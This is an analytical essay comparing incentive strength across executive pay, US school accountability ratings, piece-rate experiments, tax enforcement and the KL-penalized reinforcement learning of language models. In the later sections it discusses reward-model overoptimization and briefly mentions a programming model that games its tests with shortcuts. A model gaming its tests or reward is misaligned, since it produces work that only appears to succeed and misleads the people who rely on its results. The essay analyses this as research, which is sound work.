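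The economists Baker and Hall recognized in 2004 that the right measure depends on what the executive can do. According to Edmans and colleagues, the dollar–dollar measure suits actions that have the same dollar effect at every firm, and the dollar–percent measure suits actions whose effect is proportional to firm size. Baker and Hall estimated that an executive's effect on firm value rises by 0.4% for each 1% increase in firm size, which is between the two cases, so neither measure fits.

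The pressure on a single executive may therefore vary from one decision to another. The same shareholding can be a strong reason to avoid a bad merger and almost no reason to forgo a company jet. Edmans and colleagues accept this and recommend that boards control perks by monitoring them directly. The pressure to game should also depend on the type of action. A trick that raises the share price by 5% is worth more in dollars to the large-firm executive, but the same relative to pay. One that adds a fixed $20 million to apparent firm value is worth more to the small-firm executive, both in dollars and relative to pay.

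The choice of measure also depends on the purpose of the comparison. In Edmans and colleagues' theory, if every firm doubled in value, executive pay would also double and the dollar–dollar measure would stay the same. That measure could therefore be used to compare decades, although it misleads when comparing a large firm with a small one in the same year.

### Two ratings of pressure on schools

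School systems don't even have a single score, like the share price, that everyone's reward depends on. In the 1990s, each US state chose its own tests and consequences for schools, teachers and pupils. Researchers who wanted to know whether stronger consequences improved learning first had to rank the states by how strong their consequences were.

Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb scored states from 0 to 5 in an index first published in 2002. *Does external accountability affect student outcomes?* (Loeb and Carnoy, 2004) describes the index as a measure of the strength of accountability, based on the use of high-stakes tests to reward and sanction schools. To score 5, a state had to test pupils in several grades, reward or sanction schools for the results, and make pupils pass a test to graduate from high school. Carnoy and Loeb were not always sure of the score and gave four states two alternative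 ratings, such as 5 and 2 for New York.

Nichols, Glass and Berliner (2006), in *High-Stakes Testing and Student Achievement*, objected that Carnoy and Loeb had published little about what separated a 4 from a 5 on their index, and that they had rated the laws on the books without checking whether states enforced them. One state may have the legal power to dismiss teachers over test scores and never use it, while another has already dismissed some. Teachers in the two states would feel very different pressure under the same law.

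Nichols and colleagues therefore compiled a portfolio on each of 25 states. Each portfolio contained an essay on the state's testing system, a worksheet of possible rewards and sanctions with notes on their use, and selected newspaper stories about how the policies worked in practice. They gave pairs of portfolios to education students, nearly all of them graduates, who spent one to three hours deciding which state exerted more pressure and by how much. Around 250 people made 346 comparisons.

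Readers can judge that Texas has more pressure than Maine without a unit of pressure. Nichols and colleagues turned such comparisons into numbers using the law of comparative judgment, a method from psychology. It assumes that each state has a fixed position on a scale of perceived pressure, with random variation each time someone judges it. If Dᵢⱼ is the judged difference between states i and j, the positions s minimize the sum of (Dᵢⱼ − (sᵢ − sⱼ))². When every pair has been judged, a state's position is its average difference from all the states, plus a constant.

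The resulting Accountability Pressure Rating runs from 0.54 for Kentucky to 4.78 for Texas. The comparisons reveal only differences between states, so the zero point is a convention, and these figures do not mean that Texas exerts nine times as much pressure as Kentucky. The ratings are also less precise than they look, because the 346 comparisons were spread over 300 possible pairs of the 25 states, and most pairs had only one reader.

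### How well the ratings agree

The new rating has a correlation of 0.53 with one version of Carnoy and Loeb's scores and 0.45 with the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Each version therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the new rating. Two states can rank in opposite orders on the two measures, as the two executives did. Kentucky scores 4 on Carnoy and Loeb's index and Tennessee scores 1.5, but in the paired comparisons Kentucky has the lowest pressure of all 25 states and Tennessee has the sixth highest.

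Nichols and colleagues present their rating as the most valid one so far. As a check, they asked two experts to read all the portfolios and score each state directly, and the experts' scores correlated with the rating at 0.68 and 0.63. Because the experts read the same portfolios, this agreement is evidence that different people draw similar conclusions from those documents. It doesn't show whether the documents capture what teachers experienced. Both experts also put Kentucky in the middle of their scale, so its last place in the rating may partly depend on which students read its portfolio.

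Agreement was worse when readers had to judge how pressure had changed. Two readers independently rated five states for each year from 1985 to 2004. For North Carolina, one rated the pressure 2 from 1990 to 1995 and raised it gradually after that, while the other rated it 0 until 1995 and 4 from 1996. Both ended at 5. For Arkansas, one ended at 4 and the other at 2.

Researchers at Boston College instead rated the consequences for pupils separately from those for teachers, schools and districts, classing each as high, moderate or low. Nichols and colleagues converted this grid into a single number for each state in two ways. One gave the two kinds of stakes equal weight, and the other gave more weight to one of them. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.56, although both came from the same grid. No fact about the states could settle which conversion was right, because that depends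 on whether a threat to pupils or a threat to staff does more to change what happens in a classroom.

### Whether the choice of rating changed the findings

Both teams compared their ratings with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test separate from the states' own. Its role is roughly that of a gold reward model in experiments with language models, since practice on a state's test can raise scores on that test. Loeb and Carnoy reported significantly larger gains in eighth-grade mathematics between 1996 and 2000 in states with strong accountability. According to Dee and Jacob (2009), the relationship was strongest for Black and Hispanic pupils. Loveless (2005) considers Loeb and Carnoy's study one of the more sophisticated and notes that it controlled for school revenue and enrolment.

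Nichols and colleagues repeated the analysis with their own rating. They first found a similar result, a correlation of 0.45 between pressure and the rise in the share of eighth-graders who reached the basic level in mathematics. The correlation fell to 0.03 after they adjusted for exclusion rates, the share of pupils with disabilities or limited English whom schools left out of the national test. High-pressure states may therefore have improved their figures partly by testing fewer of the pupils likely to do badly.

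The collapse is less conclusive than it appears. When Nichols and colleagues used average scores instead of the share of pupils at the basic level, the same adjustment reduced the correlation only from 0.37 to 0.32. Pressure was not a significant predictor in a regression that included several other state characteristics, but with twelve predictors and 25 states, the regression could have detected only a large effect.

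The ethnic pattern changed too. With the new rating, the correlation with the rise in pupils at the basic level was 0.46 for Black pupils, 0.09 for Hispanic pupils and 0.05 for white pupils. The findings also differed on whether pupils stay in school. *Does external accountability affect student outcomes?* reports no significant fall in high-school completion in states with strong accountability, but Nichols and colleagues found that fewer pupils progressed from tenth to twelfth grade where pressure was higher, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.51 depending on the year.

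The change of rating cannot explain all of these differences. Nichols and colleagues also had half as many states and could not obtain the full data behind the original analysis. Their follow-up under the same title, *High-stakes Testing and Student Achievement* (Nichols, Glass and Berliner, 2012), kept the rating fixed and compared the 2004 ratings with national results up to 2009. The relationship was clearest for fourth-grade mathematics, still a different grade from the one Loeb and Carnoy had picked out, and was weaker for reading.

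Another index measures how demanding the states' rules were under No Child Left Behind, the 2002 law that extended high-stakes testing to the whole country. *Are More Stringent NCLB State Accountability Systems Associated with Better Student Outcomes?* combines the difficulty of each state's standards with details such as the minimum number of pupils a group needed for its results to count. Its relationship with achievement was inconsistent across grades and subjects. The index also mixes the difficulty of a target with the consequences of missing it. An incentive designer would want to separate these, since a target can be hard to reach even when little happens to those who miss it.

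### Why the same bonus can mean different pressure

A bonus in dollars has many of the same problems as a rating from 0 to 5, although it seems more exact. The $25,000 that California offered in merit pay is half a year's salary for a teacher earning $50,000. For the median large-firm executive in 1999, it was 0.4% of annual pay, and a bonus worth half a year's pay would have been $3.1 million.

Even that correction depends on a theory of how people respond to money. Wealthier executives tend to have larger stakes in their firms. Edmans and colleagues argue that a rich executive values her free time more, so she needs a larger stake just to work as hard as a poorer one. Becker (2006) argued that rich executives are less averse to risk, which makes it cheaper for a firm to pay them in shares, and so their larger stakes give them a stronger incentive. The stake in dollars and its ratio to pay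 are the same under both explanations.

The gain from trying harder also depends on how much the effort changes the outcome. Suppose two teachers can each earn $25,000 if their pupils reach a target. Extra work would raise the chance of the bonus from 40% to 60% for the first teacher, whose class is close to the target, and from 1% to 2% for the second, whose class is far below it. Ignoring risk, the extra work is worth $5,000 to the first teacher and $250 to the second.

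A third teacher may have no bonus but face the threat of dismissal. If her job is worth $250,000 more to her than the next best one, and extra work would cut her chance of losing it by two percentage points, that work is also worth $5,000 to her. A list of bonuses would show her under no pressure, though she has as much reason to raise the score as the first teacher. This calculation requires the actual chance of dismissal, which a statute does not provide. The sums can be much larger for executives. Edmans and colleagues note that an executive who ought to resign but stays may keep her salary for many more years, which can outweigh any loss on her shares.

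Many other stakes have no price. The worksheet that Nichols and colleagues used lists probation, loss of accreditation and state takeover as sanctions for schools, and public recognition as a reward. A pupil may have to repeat a year or go without a diploma. A head teacher might give up a good deal of money to keep her school off a published list of failing schools, but the amount would depend on her, her colleagues and the local newspaper. Some consequences also affect people who have little control over the score, such as a pupil whose school receives less money because of other pupils' results.

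### Where the usable scales came from

The more successful attempts to compare incentives began with how people respond. Edmans and colleagues compared executives across firms by dividing by pay, a choice they derived from a theory of what an executive gives up when she works. Dollars and percentage points alone would not have suggested it. Nichols and colleagues had no theory of how teachers behave and relied instead on readers' ability to imagine a whole package of laws, threats and headlines. People who had taught supplied nearly three-quarters of the judgments, and some who were teaching at the time said they were relieved not to work in the state they had read about.

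Readers cannot do the same for a language model, because they have no experience of training to draw on, but the method used for executives may have a counterpart for models. The size of a reward in training matters only relative to the weight of the KL penalty. Dividing an executive's stake by her pay makes a similar adjustment, since it compares what she gains from a higher score with what she gives up to get it. A trainer chooses the penalty and knows its exact value, but the value of what an executive gives up by working harder comes from a theory tested on the pay of executives at large American companies. That theory may not apply to a teacher or a bank clerk, let alone to a language model.

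## Can elasticities make bonuses and training comparable?

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity divided by the percentage change in another that causes it. If a 10% larger bonus raises sales by 2%, the elasticity of sales with respect to the bonus is 0.2. Because percentages have no units, elasticities seem to allow a comparison of bonuses and training without a theory of what people give up by working. The elasticity is 0.2 whether the money is measured in dollars or pounds, and a researcher could calculate the same kind of number for a model from a 10% rise in n or in training steps.

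For an input measure x and a true goal R,

elasticity of R = R′(x) × x / R(x),

where R′(x) is the slope of R at x. The elasticity of the proxy P has the same formula with P in place of R. Some theory supports using elasticities for executive pay, since Edmans and Gabaix (2008), in *Tractability and Detail-Neutrality in Incentive Contracting*, derive conditions under which the best contract fixes the elasticity of a chief executive's pay with respect to firm value.

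### One curve, several elasticities

Suppose the true goal follows R = d − 0.25d², which is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula with invented constants. At d = 1, K = d² is also 1, n is about 6.3 and R is 0.75. The slope is 0.5, so the elasticity with respect to d is 0.5 × 1/0.75, or 0.67. A 1% rise in d raises K by about 2%, so the elasticity with respect to K is half as large, at 0.33. A 1% rise in n raises K by about 0.84% at this point, so the elasticity with respect to n is 0.28.

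| d | K | n | R | Elasticity with respect to d | With respect to K | With respect to n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.11 |

An elasticity therefore doesn't depend on the input's units, but it still depends on which variable is used as the input. Converting dollars to cents multiplies every input by 100, which doesn't affect percentage changes. Converting d to K squares the input, which doubles small percentage changes. Other transformations of d can give any positive elasticity at d = 1. For example, the elasticity there is 2.0 with respect to the cube root of d and 0.07 with respect to its tenth power.

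The choice of axis can also reverse a comparison between two points on the same curve. R is 0.75 at both d = 1 and d = 3, but it is rising at d = 1 and falling at d = 3. The size of the elasticity at d = 3 is three times that at d = 1 when measured against d, but less than half when measured against n. So we can't use the elasticities to determine whether overoptimization does harm faster than early optimization does good.

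The three axes agree on the sign of the elasticity and on where it is zero, because a monotone rescaling only multiplies an elasticity by a positive number. All three therefore put the peak of the true goal at d = 2. But they disagree on the elasticity's size. If a firm's profit had an elasticity of 0.3 with respect to bonuses, that would be close to the model's elasticity at d = 1 on the K and n axes but less than half of it on the d axis, and no fact about the firm or the model determines which axis is right.

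### The ratio of two elasticities

Dividing the elasticity of the true goal by the elasticity of the proxy cancels out the input axis, because changing the axis multiplies both elasticities by the same factor. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, although a straight line did not fit it well. If the proxy score P equals d exactly, its elasticity at d = 1 is 1 with respect to d, 0.5 with respect to K and 0.42 with respect to n. The ratio is 0.67 on all three axes.

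You can calculate the ratio without knowing the input. If a new bonus raised a bank's number of accounts by 10% and its profit from them by 4%, the ratio would be 0.4. This is the elasticity of the true goal (profit) with respect to the proxy (the number of accounts), and a plot of one against the other shows the same relationship.

When both scores are zero at the baseline, the ratio compares how much of the true goal the latest point of proxy score brought with the average per point so far. A value of 0.67 means the latest point brought two-thirds as much as the average point before it. The ratio can therefore show that a proxy is getting worse, but not that it was poor from the start.

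Gao and colleagues show that when the proxy equals the true goal plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true goal rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in the proxy. This fraction is the true goal's share of the proxy's variance, so if noise makes up nine-tenths of the variance, the true goal rises by only a tenth of a point for each point the proxy rises. Yet the ratio of elasticities is 1, the same as for a perfect proxy. It falls below 1 only when further gains in the proxy bring smaller gains in the true goal than earlier ones did. Gao and colleagues expect this to happen mostly because optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

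The ratio also doesn't measure pressure. A crude sales target with a small bonus could have the same ratio as a good reward model after heavy training. The ratio can't be used to compare $25,000 with 10 nats, because both quantities cancel out.

### Percentages need a zero

A percentage change makes sense only if zero means "none". A sales count has such a zero, but a reward model's score does not. The comparisons used in training determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave the same answers preferred. Gao and colleagues set zero at the baseline model's average score, which is a reasonable convention, but the elasticity depends on it. Adding 10 to R in the illustrative curve cuts its elasticity with respect to d at d = 1 from 0.67 to 0.05. The ratio of elasticities also falls to 0.05 if the proxy is unchanged. Without that shift, R is zero at the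 baseline, so a percentage change from there is undefined.

Bonuses often have this problem on the input side because they start from zero. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, asked 9,861 online workers to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, with a point for each pair of presses. They paid every worker a flat $1 and randomly assigned the workers to 18 groups of about 550, each with a different offer or message. Five groups differed only in pay per point.

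| Cents per 100 points | Average points | Increase over no pay per point | Increase in baseline standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,521 | | |
| 0.1 | 1,883 | 24% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2,029 | 33% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2,132 | 40% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 2,175 | 43% | 0.90 |

Raising pay from zero to a tenth of a cent had a larger effect than all the later increases combined, but it has no elasticity because the percentage rise in pay is infinite. A common fix is to divide each change by the midpoint between the old and new values. Any rise from zero then counts as 200%, whether pay goes to a tenth of a cent or to 10 cents.

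Another fix is to count the flat $1 as part of pay. Moving from no pay per point to 1 cent per 100 points then raises total pay by about 20%, and the elasticity is about 1.6. Moving from 1 cent to 10 cents gives an elasticity below 0.1. Both elasticities are defined, but they measure the response to total pay rather than to pay per point.

The elasticity also depends on the choice of zero for the output. Between 1 cent and 10 cents, the elasticity of total points with respect to the piece rate is 0.03. If we count only points above the unpaid group's average, as Gao and colleagues do with reward scores, the gain rises from 508 to 654 points and the elasticity is 0.11. A comparison with a reward model would have to use 0.11.

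Researchers usually handle the missing zero by measuring changes in baseline standard deviations. Adding 10 to every reward score changes neither the gain nor the standard deviation. However, the result depends on how much the population varied at baseline. The standard deviation among unpaid workers was about 726 points, so a gain of 508 points counts as 0.70 standard deviations. If those workers had varied half as much, the same gain would count as 1.40.

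For a language model, a researcher can calculate the standard deviation of scores across all answers or only across answers to the same prompt. If half the variance in scores comes from differences between prompts, a gain of 1 standard deviation across all answers is a gain of 1.4 standard deviations across answers to the same prompt. School researchers face the same choice between the spread of pupils' scores and the spread of school averages.

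Standard deviations also make the ratio more useful. If the latest rise in the true goal is divided by the latest rise in the proxy, each measured in its own baseline standard deviations, the input axis still cancels and the ratio no longer hides noise in the proxy. Under Gao and colleagues' assumption of independent normal noise, the ratio equals the correlation between the proxy and the true goal, which is 0.32 instead of 1 for the proxy that is nine-tenths noise.

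### Do elasticities stay the same?

A common unit also needs elasticities that hold steady from one setting to another, or at least change in a predictable way. DellaVigna and Pope designed their experiment around a model in which a worker chooses her number of points, e, to maximize

(s + p)e − c(e).

Here p is her pay per point, s is her other motivation for scoring a point, such as a sense of duty, and c(e) is the disutility of effort. If c(e) is proportional to e^(1+γ), effort has a constant elasticity of 1/γ with respect to s + p. From the groups paid 0, 1 and 10 cents per 100 points, they estimated γ at 33, which gives an elasticity of 0.03. The model then predicted 2,116 points at 4 cents per 100 points and 1,893 at a tenth of a cent, both within 1% of the actual results.

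In this model, unpaid workers still have a small reason to work, s, so the input is never zero. But the estimate of s is less than a millionth of a cent per point, with a standard error many times larger. With that estimate, offering 1 cent per 100 points increases the reward for effort 14,000-fold. This figure is the increase needed to fit the unpaid group's effort if the elasticity is constant, rather than an observed change.

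The data do not show that the elasticity is constant. DellaVigna and Pope also tried an exponential cost function, under which the elasticity falls as effort rises. It predicted 2,117 points at 4 cents and 1,883 at a tenth of a cent, at least as accurately as the original function. Under the exponential function, the elasticity is about 0.04 for the unpaid group and 0.03 for the group paid 10 cents. With the original function, a different estimation method that allows workers to vary put γ at 20.5, which gives an elasticity of 0.05.

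Other experiments disagree even on whether very low pay increases effort. DellaVigna and Pope found six earlier papers that compared very low pay with none. Some reported less effort and others more, and effort fell by 0.06 standard deviations on average. In their own experiment, effort rose by about half a standard deviation.

The response to pay also changed with the task. *Stability of Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2019) recruited nearly 10,000 new workers and repeated 15 of the original treatments. The typing results replicated closely. The treatments ranked in almost the same order for men and women, for older and younger workers, and for workers with more and less education, although these groups differed in their sensitivity to pay.

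They then asked workers to code conscription cards from the Second World War. Pay hardly affected how many cards workers coded in ten minutes, but it strongly affected how many extra cards they coded after finishing a required number. The work was the same, but the ten-minute count mostly measures speed, while the number of extra cards measures willingness to continue. A company that reported only one measure could conclude that its staff ignored money or responded strongly to it, depending on which it chose.

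DellaVigna and Pope considered converting cards into typing points using the ratio of the averages, 58 cards to 1,800 points. They decided against it because a 30% increase is possible in typing but may not be in card coding. If an elasticity does not carry over between two simple online tasks, we have little reason to expect it to carry over from a sales team to a language model.

### Elasticities depend on enforcement

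The typing elasticity mostly reflects honest effort, because DellaVigna and Pope prevented or removed much of the gaming. They told workers to press the keys by hand and excluded 48 people who scored above 4,000. A pilot had suggested that nobody could physically score more than 3,500, so those people were probably using software.

Suppose instead that the experimenters had kept everyone, and that 1% of the workers paid 10 cents had run a script that scored 60,000 points, while nobody paid 1 cent had done so (these figures are invented). The average score at 10 cents would rise to about 2,750 points, and the elasticity between 1 and 10 cents would rise from 0.03 to 0.13, even though the honest workers typed no faster.

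Economists have studied this problem in taxation. The elasticity of taxable income is the percentage change in the income people report when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1%. *The Optimal Elasticity of Taxable Income* (Slemrod and Kopczuk, 2002) argues that it depends on government policy as well as people's preferences. Hours worked respond little to tax rates, but taxpayers can also evade tax, turn a business into a corporation or take their pay as capital gains. How much they do this depends on audits and the rules about what counts as income.

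A government can therefore lower the elasticity, at some administrative cost. In Slemrod and Kopczuk's model, the best policy balances this cost against the benefits, which include less waste from people rearranging their affairs to avoid tax. Lowering the elasticity is worth more when tax rates are high.

French tax records provide evidence that elasticities depend on enforcement. *The effect of tax enforcement on tax elasticities* examines a reform that tightened the enforcement of tax relief on charitable gifts. Before the reform, when enforcement was lax, the elasticity of overreported gifts was more negative than −2, so a 1% fall in the after-tax price of giving increased overreporting by more than 2%. After the reform, the elasticities of reported gifts and taxable income both shrank substantially.

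*Optimal Tax Administration* (Keen and Slemrod, 2016) uses a separate elasticity for the response of tax revenue to enforcement. An organization would likewise need two elasticities, one for how the proxy responds to the bonus and another for how it responds to checks. A larger bonus should produce fewer fake accounts at a bank that phones customers to confirm new accounts than at a bank that never checks, so the same bonus elasticity could not describe both banks.

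Elasticities can also mislead when people shift activity from one measure to another. Kopczuk sees the tax literature's neglect of interactions between tax bases as a remaining weakness. If a company owner moves income from her personal tax return to the company's, her personal taxable income falls by more than total taxable income. Similarly, a teacher who moves lessons from history to a tested subject can raise test scores without teaching more.

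### The counterpart of enforcement in a trained model

A KL penalty acts more like a smaller bonus than like enforcement, because it penalizes honest improvements as well as tricks. An audit is more selective because it reduces the reward for gaming without changing the reward for honest work.

A more accurate reward model is a better match, since it gives fewer high scores to bad answers. In Gao and colleagues' curves, larger reward models had a smaller β. For the programming model that games its tests, the equivalent would be extra tests that catch its shortcuts.

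Periodic retraining of the reward model is closer still to repeated audits. People judge fresh answers from the partly trained model, so they can mark down tricks it has recently picked up, and the next reward model learns from their judgements. For reinforcement learning that covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each round, Gao and colleagues derive

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

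The peak then moves to k times its original distance. A run with one round has zero elasticity with respect to d at its peak. At the same d, a run with four rounds still has an elasticity of 0.58, and its true goal is still rising. The runs have the same d, α and β, but only one has zero elasticity, and no choice of axis could change that.

This is a calculation, not an experimental result. It assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances covered in each round can be summed. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail with too many rounds, because each round then covers too short a distance for their formula to hold.

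The comparison with audits is also imperfect. A taxpayer may report honestly because she fears an audit that never comes, but in the reinforcement learning described here, a new reward model has no effect until training uses it, because the updates depend on the scores that answers receive. A fair comparison between a bank's elasticity and a model's would require similar levels of enforcement, and nobody knows how many rounds of retraining are equivalent to a given number of customer phone calls.

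## Can a bonus be converted into KL divergence?

Economists who study contracts have a model that can convert money into nats, although they built it for other purposes. An employee in this model can make any outcome of her work more or less likely, and the effort this takes is proportional to the KL divergence from her usual behaviour. If we knew how much money would compensate her for one nat of effort, we could calculate how many nats a given bonus would move her and compare that with a language model's 10 nats.

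### A price for each nat

Simple models of incentives let an employee choose only how hard to work, which leaves out gambling and gaming. These can change the spread of her results as well as their average. *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt* (Hebert, 2018) covers both lax effort and excessive risk-taking. According to *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability* (Krähmer, 2026), Hebert lets an entrepreneur choose any probability distribution over returns, at a cost given by a divergence, of which KL is one type. *An analytically solvable principal-agent model* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2023) gives an employee the same freedom, with effort costs related to KL divergence.

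Suppose an employee earns b dollars for each unit of score s, and each nat costs her c dollars' worth of effort, risk and discomfort. As before, p(*x*) is the share of behaviour *x* before the bonus and q(*x*) its share afterwards. She chooses q to maximize

b Σ q(*x*) s(*x*) − c Σ q(*x*) ln( q(*x*) / p(*x*) ).

Making *x* slightly more common brings in b s(*x*) per unit of probability and costs c( ln(q(*x*)/p(*x*)) + 1 ). The shares must add up to 1, so *x* can only become more common if something else becomes rarer. She therefore keeps shifting until the extra pay minus the extra cost is the same for every behaviour. Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, derive a condition of this kind for a general class of smooth costs. With a KL cost, the solution is

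q(*x*) = p(*x*) e^(b s(*x*)/c) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. This is tilting, the reweighting that reaches a given average score with the least KL divergence.

A language model trained with a KL penalty has the same optimum. The trainer maximizes the average reward r minus w times K, where w is the penalty weight, and the same steps give q(*x*) proportional to p(*x*) e^(r(*x*)/w). The ratio b/c therefore corresponds to 1/w. If an employee's cost is $100 per nat, a bonus of $5 per point gives the same optimum as a penalty weight of 20 on a reward measured in those points.

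The match holds between optima, but training may stop well short of an optimum. Some of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning also comes from changes that do not raise the score. For both reasons, a real training run with w = 20 may not end up where the formula predicts.

### What a bonus buys

The formula is easiest to use when baseline scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a bell curve by e^(bs/c) moves it to the right by bσ²/c without changing its width. In standard deviations, the shift is bσ/c, and K is half the square of the shift:

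K = ½ (bσ/c)².

The product bσ is the bonus for scoring one standard deviation higher. The following table assumes an invented cost of $100 per nat and lists the n at which the best-of-n formula gives the same K.

| Bonus per standard deviation | Shift (standard deviations) | K (nats) | Equivalent n | Average extra pay | Cost to the employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.7 | $25 | $12.50 |
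| $100 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.3 | $100 | $50 |
| $200 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 19 | $400 | $200 |
| $447 | 4.5 | 10 | 60,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The 1.7 answers in the first row mean only that the displacement is smaller than best-of-2 would produce. In the last row, the average employee scores as highly as about one in 250,000 did before the bonus. Few workplaces can have moved anyone that far, whereas language-model training routinely reaches 10 nats.

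Doubling the bonus doubles the shift and quadruples K, so d, the square root of K, grows in proportion to the bonus. Gao and colleagues used d in their curves. If the cost per nat were constant, a plot of a firm's profit against its bonus would have the same horizontal axis as their plots of gold scores, up to a constant factor.

Some bonuses are lump sums for reaching a target. Suppose a teacher will receive $25,000 if her class reaches a target, and the class would have a 10% chance without the bonus. According to the formula, the bonus multiplies her odds of success by e^(25,000/c), where c is her cost per nat. If her chance rises to 50%, her odds have gone up ninefold, so c must be 25,000/ln 9, or about $11,400 per nat. The shift from 10% to 50% is a KL divergence of 0.51 nats.

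That calculation derives the price from the displacement, so it can't by itself convert a bonus into KL divergence. The price becomes useful if it predicts her response to a different bonus. At $11,400 per nat, a $50,000 bonus should raise her chance of success to 90% and her displacement to 1.76 nats, which an employer could check.

The model also limits how much KL divergence a lump sum can produce. A teacher who goes from reaching the target one time in ten to always reaching it has moved ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and a larger prize gives her no reason to go further. To produce 10 nats, a lump sum would have to reward something she would otherwise achieve about once in 22,000 attempts. So if the model is right about how people respond, $25,000 for an ordinary target cannot equal 10 nats at any price per nat.

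### Does every nat cost the same?

DellaVigna and Pope's typing experiment suggests that the price per nat is not constant. If it were, and scores were normal, ten times the piece rate should produce ten times the shift. Raising the rate from 0.1 cents to 1 cent per 100 points increased the shift only from 0.50 to 0.70 standard deviations. Dividing the bonus per standard deviation by the shift gives the implied price, which climbs from about 1.5 cents per nat at the lowest piece rate to 81 cents at the highest. Tired fingers and limited typing speed are plausible reasons. A KL penalty has no counterpart to either, since the penalty is the same for the tenth nat as for the first.

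Economists have tested the same form of cost in work on rational inattention. In these models, people decide how carefully to study a question by weighing the benefit of a better answer against the cost of attention. Many of the models make this cost proportional to mutual information, which is the average KL divergence between a person's choice probabilities given the facts and her overall choice probabilities. Matějka and McKay show in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that the chance of choosing an option is then proportional to e^(payoff/λ) multiplied by a weight that reflects the person's prior beliefs, where λ is the cost of a unit of information.

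This has nearly the same form as the employee's choice, except that the weights depend on the cost of information, while the employee's baseline is fixed. In a task with two equally likely answers and equal rewards for each, symmetry puts the baseline at 50–50, so the difference disappears. For a reward r and a price of c per nat, the odds of a correct answer should then be e^(r/c).

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, gave 52 people a task of this kind. Each screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and the subject had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could have been right every time. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and subjects answered 50 questions at each level. At the end, the experimenters drew one question at random and paid for that one, with each point worth a one-percentage-point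 chance of winning $40.

| Reward (points) | Correct answers | K from guessing (nats) | Implied price (points per nat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 0.06 | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 0.09 | 45 |
| 70 | 73% | 0.10 | 72 |
| 95 | 75% | 0.13 | 86 |

The last two columns follow from the published choice frequencies. If the rate had stayed at 7 points per nat, subjects would have answered more than 99% of the 40-point questions correctly, and nearly all of the 95-point ones.

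Averages can exaggerate this pattern. If a group mixes people who find the task easy with people who guess at every reward, its average accuracy will respond less to rewards than it would under a constant price, even if each person's own price is constant. Dean and Neligh therefore also tested individuals. In 66 of 221 comparisons between two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly too slowly for a constant price, and in 8 it rose too fast. A cost proportional to K to the power 4.2 fitted the averages far better, and under that cost, doubling the nats multiplies the total cost by about 19. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023), the journal version published five years later, again rejects costs that are linear in Shannon entropy.

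This evidence has a gap because the calculation assumes that unpaid subjects would guess. If they would have answered 66.5% of the questions correctly without pay, the rewards explain only the improvement above that level. A rate of roughly 190 to 250 points per nat then fits all four averages, and the largest reward would have moved subjects only 0.02 nats from their unpaid behaviour. The tests on individuals make the same assumption, and the experiment had no unpaid questions to test it.

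Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018) included unpaid questions in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*. Subjects recruited online looked at 24 polygons and decided whether seven-sided or nine-sided ones were more common. The gap between the two counts was 1, 2, 3 or 6, depending on the subject. A correct answer earned between 0 and 32 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $10. On the easiest version, subjects were right more than 70% of the time without any reward, so guessing is the wrong baseline.

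Even with unpaid accuracy as the baseline, a constant price does not fit these results. At three of the four levels of difficulty, the first point of reward raised accuracy by 11 or 12 percentage points, while going from 1 point to 32 added only about 7 more. At a constant price, the log odds of a correct answer would have risen 32 times as much with 32 points as with 1, eliminating nearly all mistakes. On the hardest version, subjects with 26 points at stake were still wrong about a quarter of the time. These results cover only the 402 of 814 people who spent at least five minutes on the experiment. The rest did no better than chance at any reward, so for about half of the recruits the conversion from money to nats gives roughly zero.

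Caplin and colleagues also provide a way to measure the cost without assuming that it is proportional to anything. A subject who behaves optimally improves her accuracy A until a little more accuracy would cost her exactly what it earns. The reward r at which she reaches a given accuracy therefore equals the marginal cost of accuracy at that point. Adding up the marginal costs gives the total:

cost of reaching A(r) = r A(r) − ∫₀ʳ A(t) dt.

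On a graph of accuracy against reward, this cost is the area above the curve and below the level A(r). Reaching 76% accuracy on the hardest version cost subjects the equivalent of 1.1% of the prize, or 11 cents per question. Reaching 92% on the easiest version cost about 8 cents. An employer could draw the same kind of curve for her staff by varying a bonus at random. She would get a price schedule for each task, which is less convenient than a single price per nat but does not depend on a formula that people seem to violate.

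Even within one task, the reward needed to produce a nat may depend on how the nat is used. In another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, the number of red balls varied more widely, and subjects earned $10 for saying correctly whether it was above or below a threshold. Each ball further from the threshold raised the chance of a correct answer by about 3 percentage points. If only nats mattered, subjects would have made as many mistakes with 51 red balls as with 60, because the rewards were identical. If work is similar, a salesperson may need a small bonus to add one kind of sale and a large one to add another, although both changes have the same K.

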